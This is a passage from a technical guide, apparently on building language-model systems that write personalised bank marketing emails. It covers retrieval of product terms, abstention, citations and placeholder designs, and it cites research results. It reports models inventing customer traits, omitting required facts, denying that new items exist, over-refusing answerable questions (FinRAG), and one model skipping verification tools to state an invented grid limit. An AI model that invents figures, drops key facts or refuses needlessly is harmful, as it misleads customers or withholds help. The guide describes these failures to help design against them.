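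These tasks invite more imagination than a fund offer does, and telling the models to use only the supplied facts would probably lower the rates. When the researchers asked the same models to list what they could infer and link it to evidence, only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences were wrong. But the conventions of persuasive writing could still lead a model to put an unsupported line such as "you've worked hard for your savings" in a friendly email. The paper recommends labelling each stored item as stated, inferred from named evidence or generated without evidence, much as the type column does in the profile above.

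An invented trait can also affect later steps. In *Customer Analysis and Text Generation for Small Retail Stores* (2026), a shop asked for a customer persona based on a woman in her 50s who likes casual clothes and outdoor activities. The generated persona could include a preference for environmentally friendly products, which nobody had supplied. When the system used the persona to evaluate draft advertising, the evaluation focused on environmental friendliness and neglected the traits the shop had requested.

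### Errors that a faithful model repeats

Suppose the saver withdraws £9,000 on 2 December and the email goes out on 3 December, still showing a balance of £12,400 and charges of £86.80 a year. The customer now has £3,400, on which the charges would be £23.80, and no longer has enough in these savings to reach the £5,000 needed for the cashback. The model copied the profile correctly and the arithmetic is right, but the email is wrong because the profile still had the old balance.

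A matching error is more serious. If software attaches one customer's balance to another customer's email address, the message gives the recipient false information and discloses someone else's finances, which is a data breach.

An offer can also be wrong for the customer even when every term in it is correct. For example, many funds don't accept residents of certain countries, and a bonus may be open only to new investors. Shanivendra's design includes no eligibility check between the prediction and the message. A predictive model trained on past buyers will usually avoid such offers, but the bank shouldn't rely on that when it could check the rules exactly.

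The life-event field can produce a fourth kind of error, as in "Since you are planning to retire, now is a good time to invest." The customer may have paid for a retirement seminar on behalf of a parent. Even if the guess is right, the sentence presents it as something the bank knows and uses it as a reason to buy, which moves the message towards a personal recommendation under the UK test.

All four messages would pass a check that compared them only with the profile. To avoid these errors, the bank has to compare the profile with live records just before sending each message and keep the guesses out of the prompt.

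### Does personal data make models less accurate?

Even a correct customer profile can make the rest of the message worse. In several recent experiments, models answered the same questions with and without information about the user, and in most of these experiments, some answers were worse when the information was included.

*Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a stated preference, such as a liking for practical examples, as the personal information. The researchers repeated multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly without the preference, this time including it. GPT-4.1 got 5% wrong, and the much smaller Mistral-7B got 26% wrong.

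*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models by giving them a user's conversation history and then asking 500 factual questions whose answers had nothing to do with the user. Only 9% to 40% of the answers were correct, depending on the model and how the history was added, and accuracy fell as the researchers added more history. When they cancelled the history's effect inside the model wherever a detector predicted a problem, accuracy rose to between 58% and 86%. They built the benchmark to expose this problem, so its scores are a poor guide to how often a bank's messages would be wrong.

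More capable models seem to lose less accuracy. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a ten-field profile covering matters such as age, finances, health and preferences. Accuracy on standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge fell by up to 4.3%. A larger effect was that some models brought up personal details irrelevant to the question. On a scale where 100 means no such details, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97 with the profile in its prompt, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12. In a related test that also supplied past conversations, asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to first consider whether it needed the personal information raised its score from 16 to 91.

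#### Missing facts

The most worrying result for financial marketing is that a stored preference for short answers can lead models to leave out facts the user needs. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday questions about matters such as money, health and safety, each with two or three facts that the user needed to know. The models answered with and without a stored note that the user "prefers short, simple answers". Without the note, 4% to 16% of answers lacked at least one of these facts, depending on the model. With it, the share rose for every model, from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna and from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At least 78% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

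A short answer can still include the critical facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept a safety warning in an answer of only 23 words. Even when the user had made no request, a note describing them as anxious and bad with numbers led to more omissions in three of the five models. When the models wrote such notes themselves after an unrelated chat, omissions rose in four of them, but the earlier chat itself caused part of that rise.

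Cahyono also tested 20 choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as which type of life insurance to buy. The models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 3% to 38% of cases when given the note about short answers, and almost never when given neutral notes. In a fund email, leaving out the trade-off in this way could turn information into a recommendation.

A profile field such as "likes brief messages" is riskier than it appears. To keep the message short, the model might mention a £100 cashback offer but leave out the requirement to keep the money invested for 12 months. The message would then be misleading even though every sentence in it matched the product record.

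#### When personal data helps

Some questions can't be answered without personal data. *FinPerMA* (2026), a test built around individual people's financial histories, found that supplying the history raised overall accuracy from 0.18–0.27 to 0.41–0.47 across seven models. The form of the data also mattered. Systems that retrieved original passages recovered about 88% of the possible gain for one model, while systems that stored summaries or profiles recovered 54% to 79%, probably because summaries discard details.

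These experiments suggest settling the content before personalising it, although none of them tested a marketing message with approved terms in the prompt, where the model can copy the facts instead of recalling them. Okite and colleagues reduced errors by having one step write the answer without the preference and another adapt it to the user. Cahyono had models list the essential points before they received the profile, which restored more of the missing content in four of the five models. Instructing the models not to omit important information mostly led them to say that they had left something out. For the fund email, the bank could set the charges, the cashback condition and the warning before letting the model adjust the tone.

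### Which data may the bank use?

Data protection law in the UK and the EU requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for its purpose. This principle, called data minimisation, applies to each field in the prompt. The fund email doesn't need the customer's balance, because it could say that the charges on £10,000 would be £70 a year. That version would remove the risk of quoting an out-of-date balance and look less like personal advice, though it would be slightly less helpful to a customer with £12,400.

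Minimisation also covers how long a firm keeps data. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversational payments assistant at Ryt Bank, a licensed bank in Malaysia, that discards a customer's prompts and the model's inferences when a session ends. A marketing system can't discard all its data this quickly, because the firm needs records of what it sent and why. But the firm can restrict access to those records and delete working copies of the profile.

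#### Sensitive inferences

UK and EU law gives extra protection to data about matters such as health, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, and a guess about one of these can count as protected data. Payment and purchase records make such guesses easy. In the tests on Amazon purchases, the system linked a personal-development workbook to someone who had recently begun "a mental health or therapy journey", with a score of 0.45. Mitsuhashi and colleagues excluded sexual orientation from the system, which is safer than inferring it and filtering it out later.

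Financial hardship needs similar care, though it isn't on the legal list. A bank has good reason to know that a customer is missing payments, because it should probably leave that customer out of an investment or loan campaign. The language model doesn't need this information, so the bank can use a hardship field to stop a message without including the field in a prompt. The field should be based on observed events such as missed payments, because the system guessed job loss so poorly.

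#### Objections to marketing

In the UK and the EU, anyone can object to direct marketing at any time, and the firm must stop. The right also covers profiling for marketing, so the bank must stop scoring the customer for offers as well as sending them. In the United States, a firm must honour an opt-out from commercial email within 10 business days. Because a campaign can take days to prepare, the bank should check the permission field again on the day it sends the message.

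#### Discriminatory targeting in credit

Offers of credit also carry a risk of discrimination, because choosing who hears about a loan affects who gets one. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age and marital status. A predictive model can produce unequal results without receiving any of this information, for example if it learns that people in certain postcodes rarely respond. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group.

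Federal protection against disparate impact in lending weakened in 2026. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that effectively removes disparate impact as a basis for liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants to statements that show an intent to discriminate. Encouraging messages aimed at particular groups no longer fall under that ban, so lenders have more freedom to target their marketing. In August, the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

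The CFPB's rule took effect on 21 July, but courts may not accept the agency's reading of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued to challenge the rule, Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful, state laws may be stricter, and the UK still prohibits indirect discrimination. A lender that stopped testing for unequal results would be relying on the courts to uphold the rule.

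A model may word the same offer differently for different groups. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) found that three models wrote more assertive messages for men and younger people, and warmer, softer ones for women and older people. Adding context to the prompt widened the gap. The messages weren't about finance, but a loan offer that urges one group to act and reassures another could influence who applies. A lender can check for this by generating the same offer several times, changing only the age or gender. Leaving both fields out of the prompt removes the most direct cause, although a first name or a list of recent purchases can still reveal a customer's age or gender.

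## How does the system find the right product terms and rules?

The customer profile lists the chosen offer, but the charges, conditions and warnings are in the bank's own documents. Retrieval software has to find them and put them in the prompt. If it fetches last year's fee sheet, the model can copy every figure correctly and still write an inaccurate email. Most retrieval systems search by similarity of meaning, which works well for questions about rules but poorly for picking one product record out of several that look almost the same.

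### How similarity search works

1. Software splits each document into passages, called chunks. In *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, 25 annual reports became 4,490 chunks of 350 tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word). A careless split can put a cashback offer in one chunk and its condition in the next.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
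3. The same model turns the search query into a vector, and software compares it with each chunk's vector using cosine similarity.
4. Software sorts the chunks by this score, keeps the top few (often five or ten) and pastes them into the prompt.

The cosine similarity of a query *q* and a chunk *d* is:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

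Suppose vectors had only two numbers. The query "investment fund charges" is (3, 4), this year's fee sheet is (4, 3), last year's is (5, 4), and a page of branch opening hours is (4, −3). The scores are 0.96 for this year's sheet, 0.97 for last year's and 0 for the opening hours. The search correctly rejects the opening hours, but it wrongly ranks last year's fee sheet above this year's.

### Why the closest match can be the wrong record

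The fictional bank's store might hold these four records for one fund. A share class is a version of a fund with its own charges, often for a particular type of customer.

| Product code | Fund charge | Country | Customers | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FND-A | 0.50% | UK | Retail | 1 Jan to 31 Dec 2025 |
| FND-A | 0.45% | UK | Retail | From 1 Jan 2026 |
| FND-B | 0.75% | UK | Advised clients | From 1 Jan 2026 |
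| FND-A | 0.55% | Ireland | Retail | From 1 Jan 2026 |

Only the second record is right for the saver with £12,400. Including the 0.25% platform fee, it gives yearly charges of £86.80, while last year's record would give £93 and the class B record would give £124. The four documents probably share nearly all their wording.

Embedding models are bad at distinguishing between texts that differ only in a number. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two candidate answers that differed only in a number. For example, the candidate answers to "Who owns over 15% of the company?" gave one investor a 20% stake or a 5% stake. On average, the models scored the right answer higher only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model reached about 70% when the numbers were percentages. A marketing system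 doesn't usually search for a particular charge, but if its embeddings barely reflect numbers, two fee sheets that differ only in their numbers will get nearly the same score.

Successive versions of a document cause the same problem. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally similar to a question about it. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect with 547 questions about 355 dated versions of five UK Acts of Parliament. Four language models answered 21% to 26% of the questions correctly with ordinary retrieval, and 68% to 75% with a system that tracked versions. The gap might be smaller for fee sheets, because some of the questions were about when a provision had changed, which a marketing system never needs to know.

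Similarity search also has trouble finding the right company's documents. Amin (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, indexed 508,714 chunks of text about business risks from 5,210 companies, then asked five questions, each about a single company, three times each. Similarity search passed 3 of the 15 attempts. A system that first matched the company to its official identifier passed all 15. The test was small, but the explanation is convincing. Two companies can describe a supply problem in much the same words, so the meaning of a passage doesn't show which company wrote it. The sheets for share classes A and B are even more alike, because both carry the fund's name.

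### Looking the record up instead

A marketing system has an advantage over a chatbot here, because it already knows which product it is selling. The predictive model's decision can carry a product code, and an ordinary database query can then ask for the record where:

- the product code is FND-A
- the country is the UK
- the customer type is retail
- the sending date falls within the period when the terms are in force

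These conditions are hard filters that exclude a record completely, whereas a low similarity score only moves it down the list. The date filter should use the day the bank sends the email. If the bank drafts a message on 30 December and sends it after the charge changes on 1 January, filtering by the draft date would give the customer the old charge.

Stuhlmann and colleagues found that most of the benefit of their version-tracking system came from this kind of filtering. On questions about software documentation, a plain filter on document and version reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with about 40% for ordinary retrieval with the same language model. Adding an elaborate graph of the documents helped little, except on questions about what had changed.

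Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *TimelyRAG*. They generated 12,000 questions in Korean about company policies, laws, university rules and terms of service that had been amended several times. They then scored how near the top each method ranked the right documents, where 1 is perfect. Keyword search scored 0.21, and adding a rule-based filter on effective dates lowered it to 0.17. But a filter that used the benchmark's own correct dates had the best score of any method, 0.33. This suggests that wrong dates, rather than the filtering itself, lowered the score. A bank sets the dates itself when it approves a record, so it should be able to get them right.

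The Korean questions also include cases where an old rule still applies to some people, such as students who enrolled before a certain year. The same happens at banks, where customers who opened an account before a price rise may keep the old platform fee, so the newest record isn't always the right one. Each record has to include which customers it covers, and the customer profile needs the field that determines whether a customer qualifies, such as the account's opening date.

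The system can't reliably find the right charge if the store contains a brochure, a web page and an old FAQ that all state it. It is safer to keep one approved record, with a named owner, for each combination of product, country, customer type and period, and to take terms only from these records. When a charge changes, staff should give the old record an end date instead of overwriting it. The bank can then show which terms were in force when it sent a particular message, while the system excludes expired records from its searches.

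Product terms and rules also belong in separate stores. If they shared one, a search could return five passages of wording guidance and leave no room in the prompt for the fee sheet. The guidance may also contain example figures, such as a sample interest rate, that the model could wrongly use as the terms of the offer.

### Searching the rules

The bank can look up some rules the same way it looks up a charge. For example, the country, product type and channel determine the risk warning for a UK retail fund email. Other guidance is harder to file under a code, and similarity search is useful for finding it. An email that mentions cashback may need a passage about incentives and another about prominence, and those passages may not contain either word.

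It still needs help with exact terms. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a study from September, built a search system for the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi's financial centre, which they divided into 13,705 passages. They started from LegalBERT, a model that already knew legal vocabulary, and improved it in stages. They also combined it with BM25, a standard keyword method that favours passages containing the query's rarer words:

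combined score = 0.8 × vector score + 0.2 × keyword score

Vector search gives too little weight to rule numbers, defined terms and names, which keyword search catches. The researchers measured how often the right passage appeared in the first ten results.

| Method | Right passage in the top ten |
|---|---|
| LegalBERT without further training | 25.6% |
| After training to recognise whether a passage supports a claim | 49.5% |
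| After further training to separate right passages from others | 73.2% |
| With keyword search added | 77.4% |
| Keyword search alone | 67.8% |
| E5-large-v2, the best general-purpose embedding model tested | 75.8% |

Adding keyword search also moved the right passages higher in the results. The final system beat the general-purpose model only narrowly, so a bank might reasonably decide the extra training isn't worth the trouble. More importantly, even the best method missed the right passage more than a fifth of the time, so a bank shouldn't rely on search for any rule that a message must follow.

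Labels can improve a search like this. Dadopoulos (2025), in *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering*, got the largest gains on questions about company filings by adding descriptive labels to each chunk before turning it into a vector. But a label inside the vector is only one influence on the score, so the bank needs a filter to keep Irish guidance out of a UK email.

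### When the record is missing

A record can be missing because staff haven't loaded a new product, the old terms expired before anyone approved new ones, or somebody mistyped a code. An exact lookup makes a missing record easy to detect. If the lookup returns no record, or more than one, software can stop the message before the language model is involved. It can also check the record for empty fields.

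Similarity search doesn't indicate when it has found nothing relevant, because it always returns the nearest passages, however poor the match. The model then has to detect that the required information is missing, and abstain.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether 27 models would admit that they lacked an answer, using the video game Minecraft. The models had access to pages from the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025 and were asked 300 questions about items that had no page until later. Without retrieval, they admitted that they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time on average. With one round of retrieval, they did so 56.4% of the time, probably because the passages made the gap easier to see. When the models could ask for more passages, the rate fell to 46.4%, and accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. Neither larger nor newer models were reliably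 better at abstaining.

Some models denied that the new item existed. Asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that the game had no such item and that it would give no protection. A marketing model that finds no mention of a new cashback offer could write "there is no cashback on this fund", which is as much an invention as a made-up amount. The researchers let models use their own knowledge as well as the passages, so telling them to use only the passages might make them abstain more often.

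Telling a model to abstain works when the information is absent. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to abstain if the passages were insufficient. They answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing. But when one passage contained a fluent, wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and in 63% of those cases they repeated the planted error. Asking them to reason first barely helped. Larger models may do better, but last year's fee sheet is a hard case for any model, because it looks complete and a sentence such as "the fund charge is 0.50%" doesn't show that the figure has expired. The date filter has to remove the sheet before the model sees it.

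A record can also be incomplete. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines questions that the sources only partly cover, where a model should answer some parts and abstain on others. This is sensible for a chatbot but can be dangerous for an offer, because the email could promise the cashback without its condition. If the record is incomplete, the bank should hold back the whole message.

### FinRAG-12B: training a model to decline

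*FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, May 2026) describes a banking model trained to answer customers' questions from retrieved passages and to abstain. The model does not write marketing, but it is a rare example of a banking model with published results on abstention and on use by real customers. Most of the team works for Backbase, which sells software to banks.

They started from Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and trained it on 98,648 examples in two stages.

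| Stage | Source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public set of questions with documents and cited answers | 43,581 |
| 1 | Generated questions about US company filings | 16,773 |
| 2 | Financial web pages matched to common customer questions | 20,499 |
| 2 | Banking questions that the passages could not answer | 17,795 |

For the company filings, the researchers had models write questions at four levels of difficulty and shorten them to resemble what customers type. They then mixed the passage containing each answer with three to seven similar but unhelpful passages.

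The examples in the last row trained the model to abstain. Each paired a question from a real banking conversation with passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, and the correct response was "I don't know." The researchers tried proportions from 10% to 30% and settled on 22%. With too few of these examples, the model made up answers, and above 26% it refused too many questions it could have answered. The paper gives 22% as their share of the training mixture, but the 17,795 examples are 18% of the total. They equal 22% of the number of other examples, which may be what the researchers meant.

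The test used 258 questions from three financial institutions. Each question came with five passages, of which one or two were relevant. Some questions had no answer in the passages.

| Model | Refused to answer | Citation quality (out of 100) | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, untuned | 4.3% | 80.2 | 5.70 |
| FinRAG-12B | 12.0% | 73.1 | 6.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 70.8 | 5.72 |

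Katerenchuk and colleagues argue that the untuned model refused too rarely and GPT-4.1, now an old model, too often. We can't confirm this from the refusal rates alone, because the right rate depends on how many questions were unanswerable, and the paper doesn't give that number. Comparing training methods is more informative. A version trained in the same two stages refused 13.2% of the questions, or about 34, and 56% of those refusals were correct. It could have answered the other 15 questions. When the researchers mixed all the data into a single stage, the model refused 46.5% of questions, and only 39% of those refusals were correct.

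Training also lowered citation quality by 7.1 points. The researchers say this is because the untuned model cited many passages whether or not they were relevant, while FinRAG-12B cites selectively. They may be right, but the score was supposed to reward relevance, so indiscriminate citing should have lowered the untuned model's score. It is at least as plausible that learning to refuse made FinRAG-12B somewhat worse at citing.

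More than 40 financial institutions use the system. At one large US credit union, the researchers compared it with an older model on 3,297 customer questions from May to December 2025, using the same documents for both. The share of questions resolved without transferring the customer to staff rose from 77.4% to 84.5%. Customer satisfaction rose from 59.5% to 62.9%, which could be due to chance. Neither figure measures whether the answers were correct, and a customer who believes a wrong answer may still be satisfied.

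A marketing system should probably be more cautious than a chatbot. A needless refusal wastes the time of a customer who asks a chatbot about a mortgage penalty, but nobody is waiting for an unsolicited fund email. If the system holds back a fifth of its drafts, the bank loses some sales, which is usually better than quoting the wrong fee to thousands of people.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant passages

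Even a good search returns passages that don't help. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) proposed preparing a model for this with retrieval-augmented fine-tuning. Each training example contains a question, several irrelevant passages and usually the right one. The target answer includes the reasoning and quotes the words it relies on. On questions about one collection of software documentation, a small Llama 2 model trained this way scored 74%. The same model scored 43% when it was trained on questions and answers without passages and then given passages in the test. On yes-or-no medical questions, the gain was under two points.

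In some of the examples, Zhang and colleagues left out the right passage but kept the full answer, so the model had to memorise it. A bank should not copy this part, because a model that has memorised a charge of 0.50% may keep writing it after the charge has changed.

Deußer and colleagues adapted the method for their Abu Dhabi rulebooks and changed exactly this. The right passage was missing from 30% of their examples, but the model that wrote the target answers, GPT-4o-mini, had instructions to state when the documents didn't settle the question. They used only 150 to 200 training examples per model and scored the answers with a measure called RePASs:

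RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

E measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer's sentences, C measures how far the passages contradict those sentences, and O is the share of the obligations in the passages that the answer covers. Training raised the score from 0.668 to 0.725 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.673 to 0.713 for Teuken-7B and from 0.594 to 0.666 for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Qwen did equally well without training when its prompt included three worked examples. The researchers couldn't get the training to work on two other models.

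The gains also did not carry over reliably to another country's law. On questions about Australian court cases, the trained versions of Qwen and Gemma did worse than the untrained ones, and only Teuken improved. A bank that trained a model on UK rules would have to test it again, and probably retrain it, before using it in Ireland.

In a further check, Qwen answered some of the Abu Dhabi questions without any passages and scored 0.657, only 0.011 below its score with retrieval but no training. Its answers sounded plausible but misstated obligations and cited nothing. They were also so vague that the passages rarely contradicted them, and the lower C offset most of the penalty for omitting obligations. The training may well have improved grounding, but RePASs can't show that it did.

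### What a citation guarantees

The model generates a citation in a draft, such as "[2]" after a charge, in the same way as the rest of the text. Software can check that passage 2 exists, that it was in the prompt, and that it comes from the approved record for the right product and date. Citations let a reviewer go straight to the source, and an uncited charge is an obvious reason to stop a message.

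A citation doesn't guarantee that the cited passage supports the sentence, because the model may add one only to follow its instructions. On a public test of 150 questions about company filings, 97.3% of FinRAG-12B's answers included a citation, but its accuracy score was only 0.284 out of 1. Differences in wording may explain part of the low score.

A verbatim quotation like those RAFT uses is stronger evidence, because software can search the record for the exact words. For a fund email, the bank could require a citation to a single field for each figure, such as the fund charge in the current FND-A record, and compare the two values automatically. This check would catch a wrong charge, but not unapproved advice. It would also miss an omitted cashback condition, since a missing sentence has no citation to check.

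## Can the model be kept from writing figures and warnings itself?

A model can miscopy a value even when the right record is in its prompt. *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (2026), a study of models that write database queries, describes cases where the model slightly altered an exact value from the prompt, for example by adding a space. A bank can rule out such slips in a fund email by having ordinary software write the figures and warnings. It can do this in several ways, which differ in how much of the message the model still writes.

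| Design | What the model does | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Approved messages | Picks one message from a list | Sends it exactly as approved |
| Fixed template | Picks what goes in the gaps | Supplies the sentences and inserts the values |
| Placeholders | Writes the sentences, with a marker wherever a term belongs | Replaces each marker with the approved value |
| Locked warnings | Writes the whole offer, including the figures | Adds the approved warning |

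The safest design is to have the model pick from a list of approved messages. If compliance staff have approved 20 fund emails, the model returns only the number of one of them, so it can choose a poor email for a customer but can't change a charge stated in it. This task hardly needs a language model, since the predictive model that chooses the offer could choose the email too.

In a template, software can also choose the words that depend on a figure. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a program wrote sentences about share prices, using a simple rule to choose between "increase" and "decrease", so the model never had to work out whether a price had risen or fallen. But the researchers then asked the model to summarise those sentences, so it still had to copy the numbers.

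Locked warnings offer the least protection, because the model still writes the charges. They work best in combination with placeholders.

### Why a valid format can contain a false value

Software can use a model's output only if the output has a predictable form. Developers specify this form in an output schema, a machine-readable list of the fields the output must contain and the values each field may take. For the fund email, a schema might require an opening chosen from five approved sentences and a body of ordinary text.

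Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model writes. Before the model picks each token, software sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the rest. For an allowed token *t*:

p′(t) = p(t) / (total probability of all allowed tokens)

Suppose the channel field allows only "email" or "text", and each is one token. The model gives "letter" a probability of 0.6, "email" 0.3 and "text" 0.1. Software removes "letter", and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The output will fit the schema, but if this customer accepts offers only by post, both allowed answers are wrong.

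*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks, such as extracting prices from a receipt. Between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs fitted the schema without constraints, and all of them did with constraints. Accuracy also improved, mainly because the models stopped writing prices in the wrong format, but some errors remained. One model that had to compose an email wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body and received full marks because it had included every required field.

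Larger models have the same problem. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right. The scoring was strict ("United States" counted as wrong if the answer was "American"), and many questions required combining facts from two passages. Copying a charge from a short product record is much easier, so the error rate should be far lower.

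A schema can even cause errors. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated, and may hallucinate as a result. The Structured Outputs feature also requires the model to fill in every field. If the schema has a cashback field and the fund offers no cashback, the model must be allowed to return an empty value, or it may invent an amount.

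Researchers are extending these methods from format to meaning, but according to *AGDecode* (2026), constraints on meaning are much more complex and slower to apply. Even the format guarantee depends on the software working correctly. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for one method. The researchers did this because they had found bugs in carefully built systems.

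### The fund email with placeholders

With placeholders, the model receives a list of names it may use and a description of each. For the fictional bank's saver, the list might be:

| Placeholder | Source | Text that software inserts |
|---|---|---|
| {{fund.total_charge}} | Fund charge plus platform fee | 0.70% |
| {{customer.balance}} | Account ledger | £12,400 |
| {{calc.annual_charge}} | 12,400 × 0.0070 | £86.80 |
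| {{offer.cashback}} | Product record | £100 |
| {{offer.cashback_condition}} | Product record | invest £5,000 or more and keep it invested for 12 months |
| {{fund.warning}} | Product record | The value of investments can fall, and you may get back less than you put in. |

The model then writes:

> You can invest in our fund from your account. The charges come to {{fund.total_charge}} a year. On {{customer.balance}}, that would be {{calc.annual_charge}} a year. We will pay you {{offer.cashback}} cashback if you {{offer.cashback_condition}}. {{fund.warning}}

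Before inserting any values, software checks the draft:

1. It confirms that every placeholder is on the list, that the warning is present, and that the cashback condition appears whenever the cashback does.
2. It removes the placeholders and searches the remaining text for digits. If it finds one, the model must have typed it, so the software rejects the draft.

This draft passes both checks. Software looks up the values, does the multiplication and produces the finished email:

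> You can invest in our fund from your account. The charges are 0.70% a year, which would be £86.80 on £12,400. We will pay you £100 cashback if you invest £5,000 or more and keep it invested for 12 months. The value of investments can fall, and you may get back less than you put in.

The software has to search for digits before it fills in the placeholders, because the finished email is full of legitimate digits. Suppose the model had written "The charges come to {{fund.total_charge}} a year, or about £7 a month." Without the placeholder, the sentence still contains a 7, so the software rejects it. The figure is about right, since £86.80 a year is £7.23 a month, but the check is simple and reliable because it rejects every figure the model typed, whether or not it is correct.

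A bank can also block digits as the model writes. OpenAI's schemas can require a piece of text to match a pattern that excludes digits, though this option isn't available for fine-tuned models.

Telling the model to use placeholders isn't enough without such a check. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes a system for assessing connections to an electricity grid, in which separate programs calculate the limits. When asked about one connection point, DeepSeek-R1 skipped those programs and gave a limit of "approximately 127 MW", although the verified limit was 3.9 MW.

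The digit search misses terms that the model writes in words, such as "half a per cent", "seven pounds a month" or an invented offer of "no fees in your first year". The software therefore also needs a list of number words and of words and phrases such as "free", "no fees" and "double".

### From symbolic references to locked claims

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues showed in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) that language models could write with placeholders without special training. They gave tables of data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for text with placeholders in double braces. Short biographies written this way were usually about as good as ordinary output, but summaries of basketball games were slightly worse.

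When three of the researchers checked the markers in 20 basketball summaries, more than 99.5% pointed to the right field. Searching the table for matching numbers after the summary was written found the right field less than half the time, because many players had the same scores. In the worst test, 4% of outputs contained at least one marker that the software couldn't fill, so it printed "undefined" instead. A bank should block any message where this happens.

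The researchers also had 60 people look for errors in the summaries. Readers who could see the source of each number finished 20% faster but were no better at finding the errors. So the main benefit for a bank is that software inserts the right value. The bank shouldn't expect the markers to make its reviewers more accurate.

The method also let models write their own calculations inside the markers. On school mathematics problems with large numbers, GPT-4 got 75% right this way, compared with 64% when it did the arithmetic itself. Many of the remaining errors were formulas that looked sensible but were wrong. A bank should write the formula for {{calc.annual_charge}} itself and let the model refer to it only by name.

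#### Proof-Carrying Numbers

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a proposal from the World Bank, lets the model write the number but has it wrap the number in a tag with the identifier of a source record. Before the text appears on screen, software compares the number with the record and marks it as verified only if they match. All other numbers stay unmarked or get a warning.

The firm decides whether a match requires exact equality or can also include rounding, equivalent forms such as "5K" for 5,000, or approximate figures marked by a word such as "about". In Solatorio's example, the record gives economic growth in the Philippines as 5.69201612823412%, the model writes 5.69%, and the rule requiring exact equality flags it.

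Looser rules are dangerous for charges. A rule that allows rounding to the nearest whole number would let a message give a fund charge of 0.45% as 0%.

Solatorio proves that software following this protocol marks a number as verified only if it matches a record under the chosen rule. The paper doesn't report how often models tag their numbers correctly. A bank can't sensibly tell a customer in an email that a charge is unverified, so it would have to block the message. Placeholders avoid this problem because the model never types the number.

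Solatorio left calculated figures to future work. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) goes further by using a proof checker to confirm that a result follows from recorded inputs. A proof checker is probably excessive for multiplying a balance by a charge, which ordinary tested code can do.

#### Measured results

In *Think Fast, Talk Smart*, Cheng, Han and Sun (2026) measured how much it helps to have software do the analysis instead of the model. The researchers work for Eight Sleep, which sells sleep-tracking products, and they tested six models on 280 nights of customers' data. When software calculated the comparisons and chose what to report, and the model only worded the result, an average of 0.7% of the numerical claims were wrong. When the model did everything in one step, with worked examples in the prompt, 3.4% to 38.9% were wrong, depending on the model, even though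 every output had a valid format.

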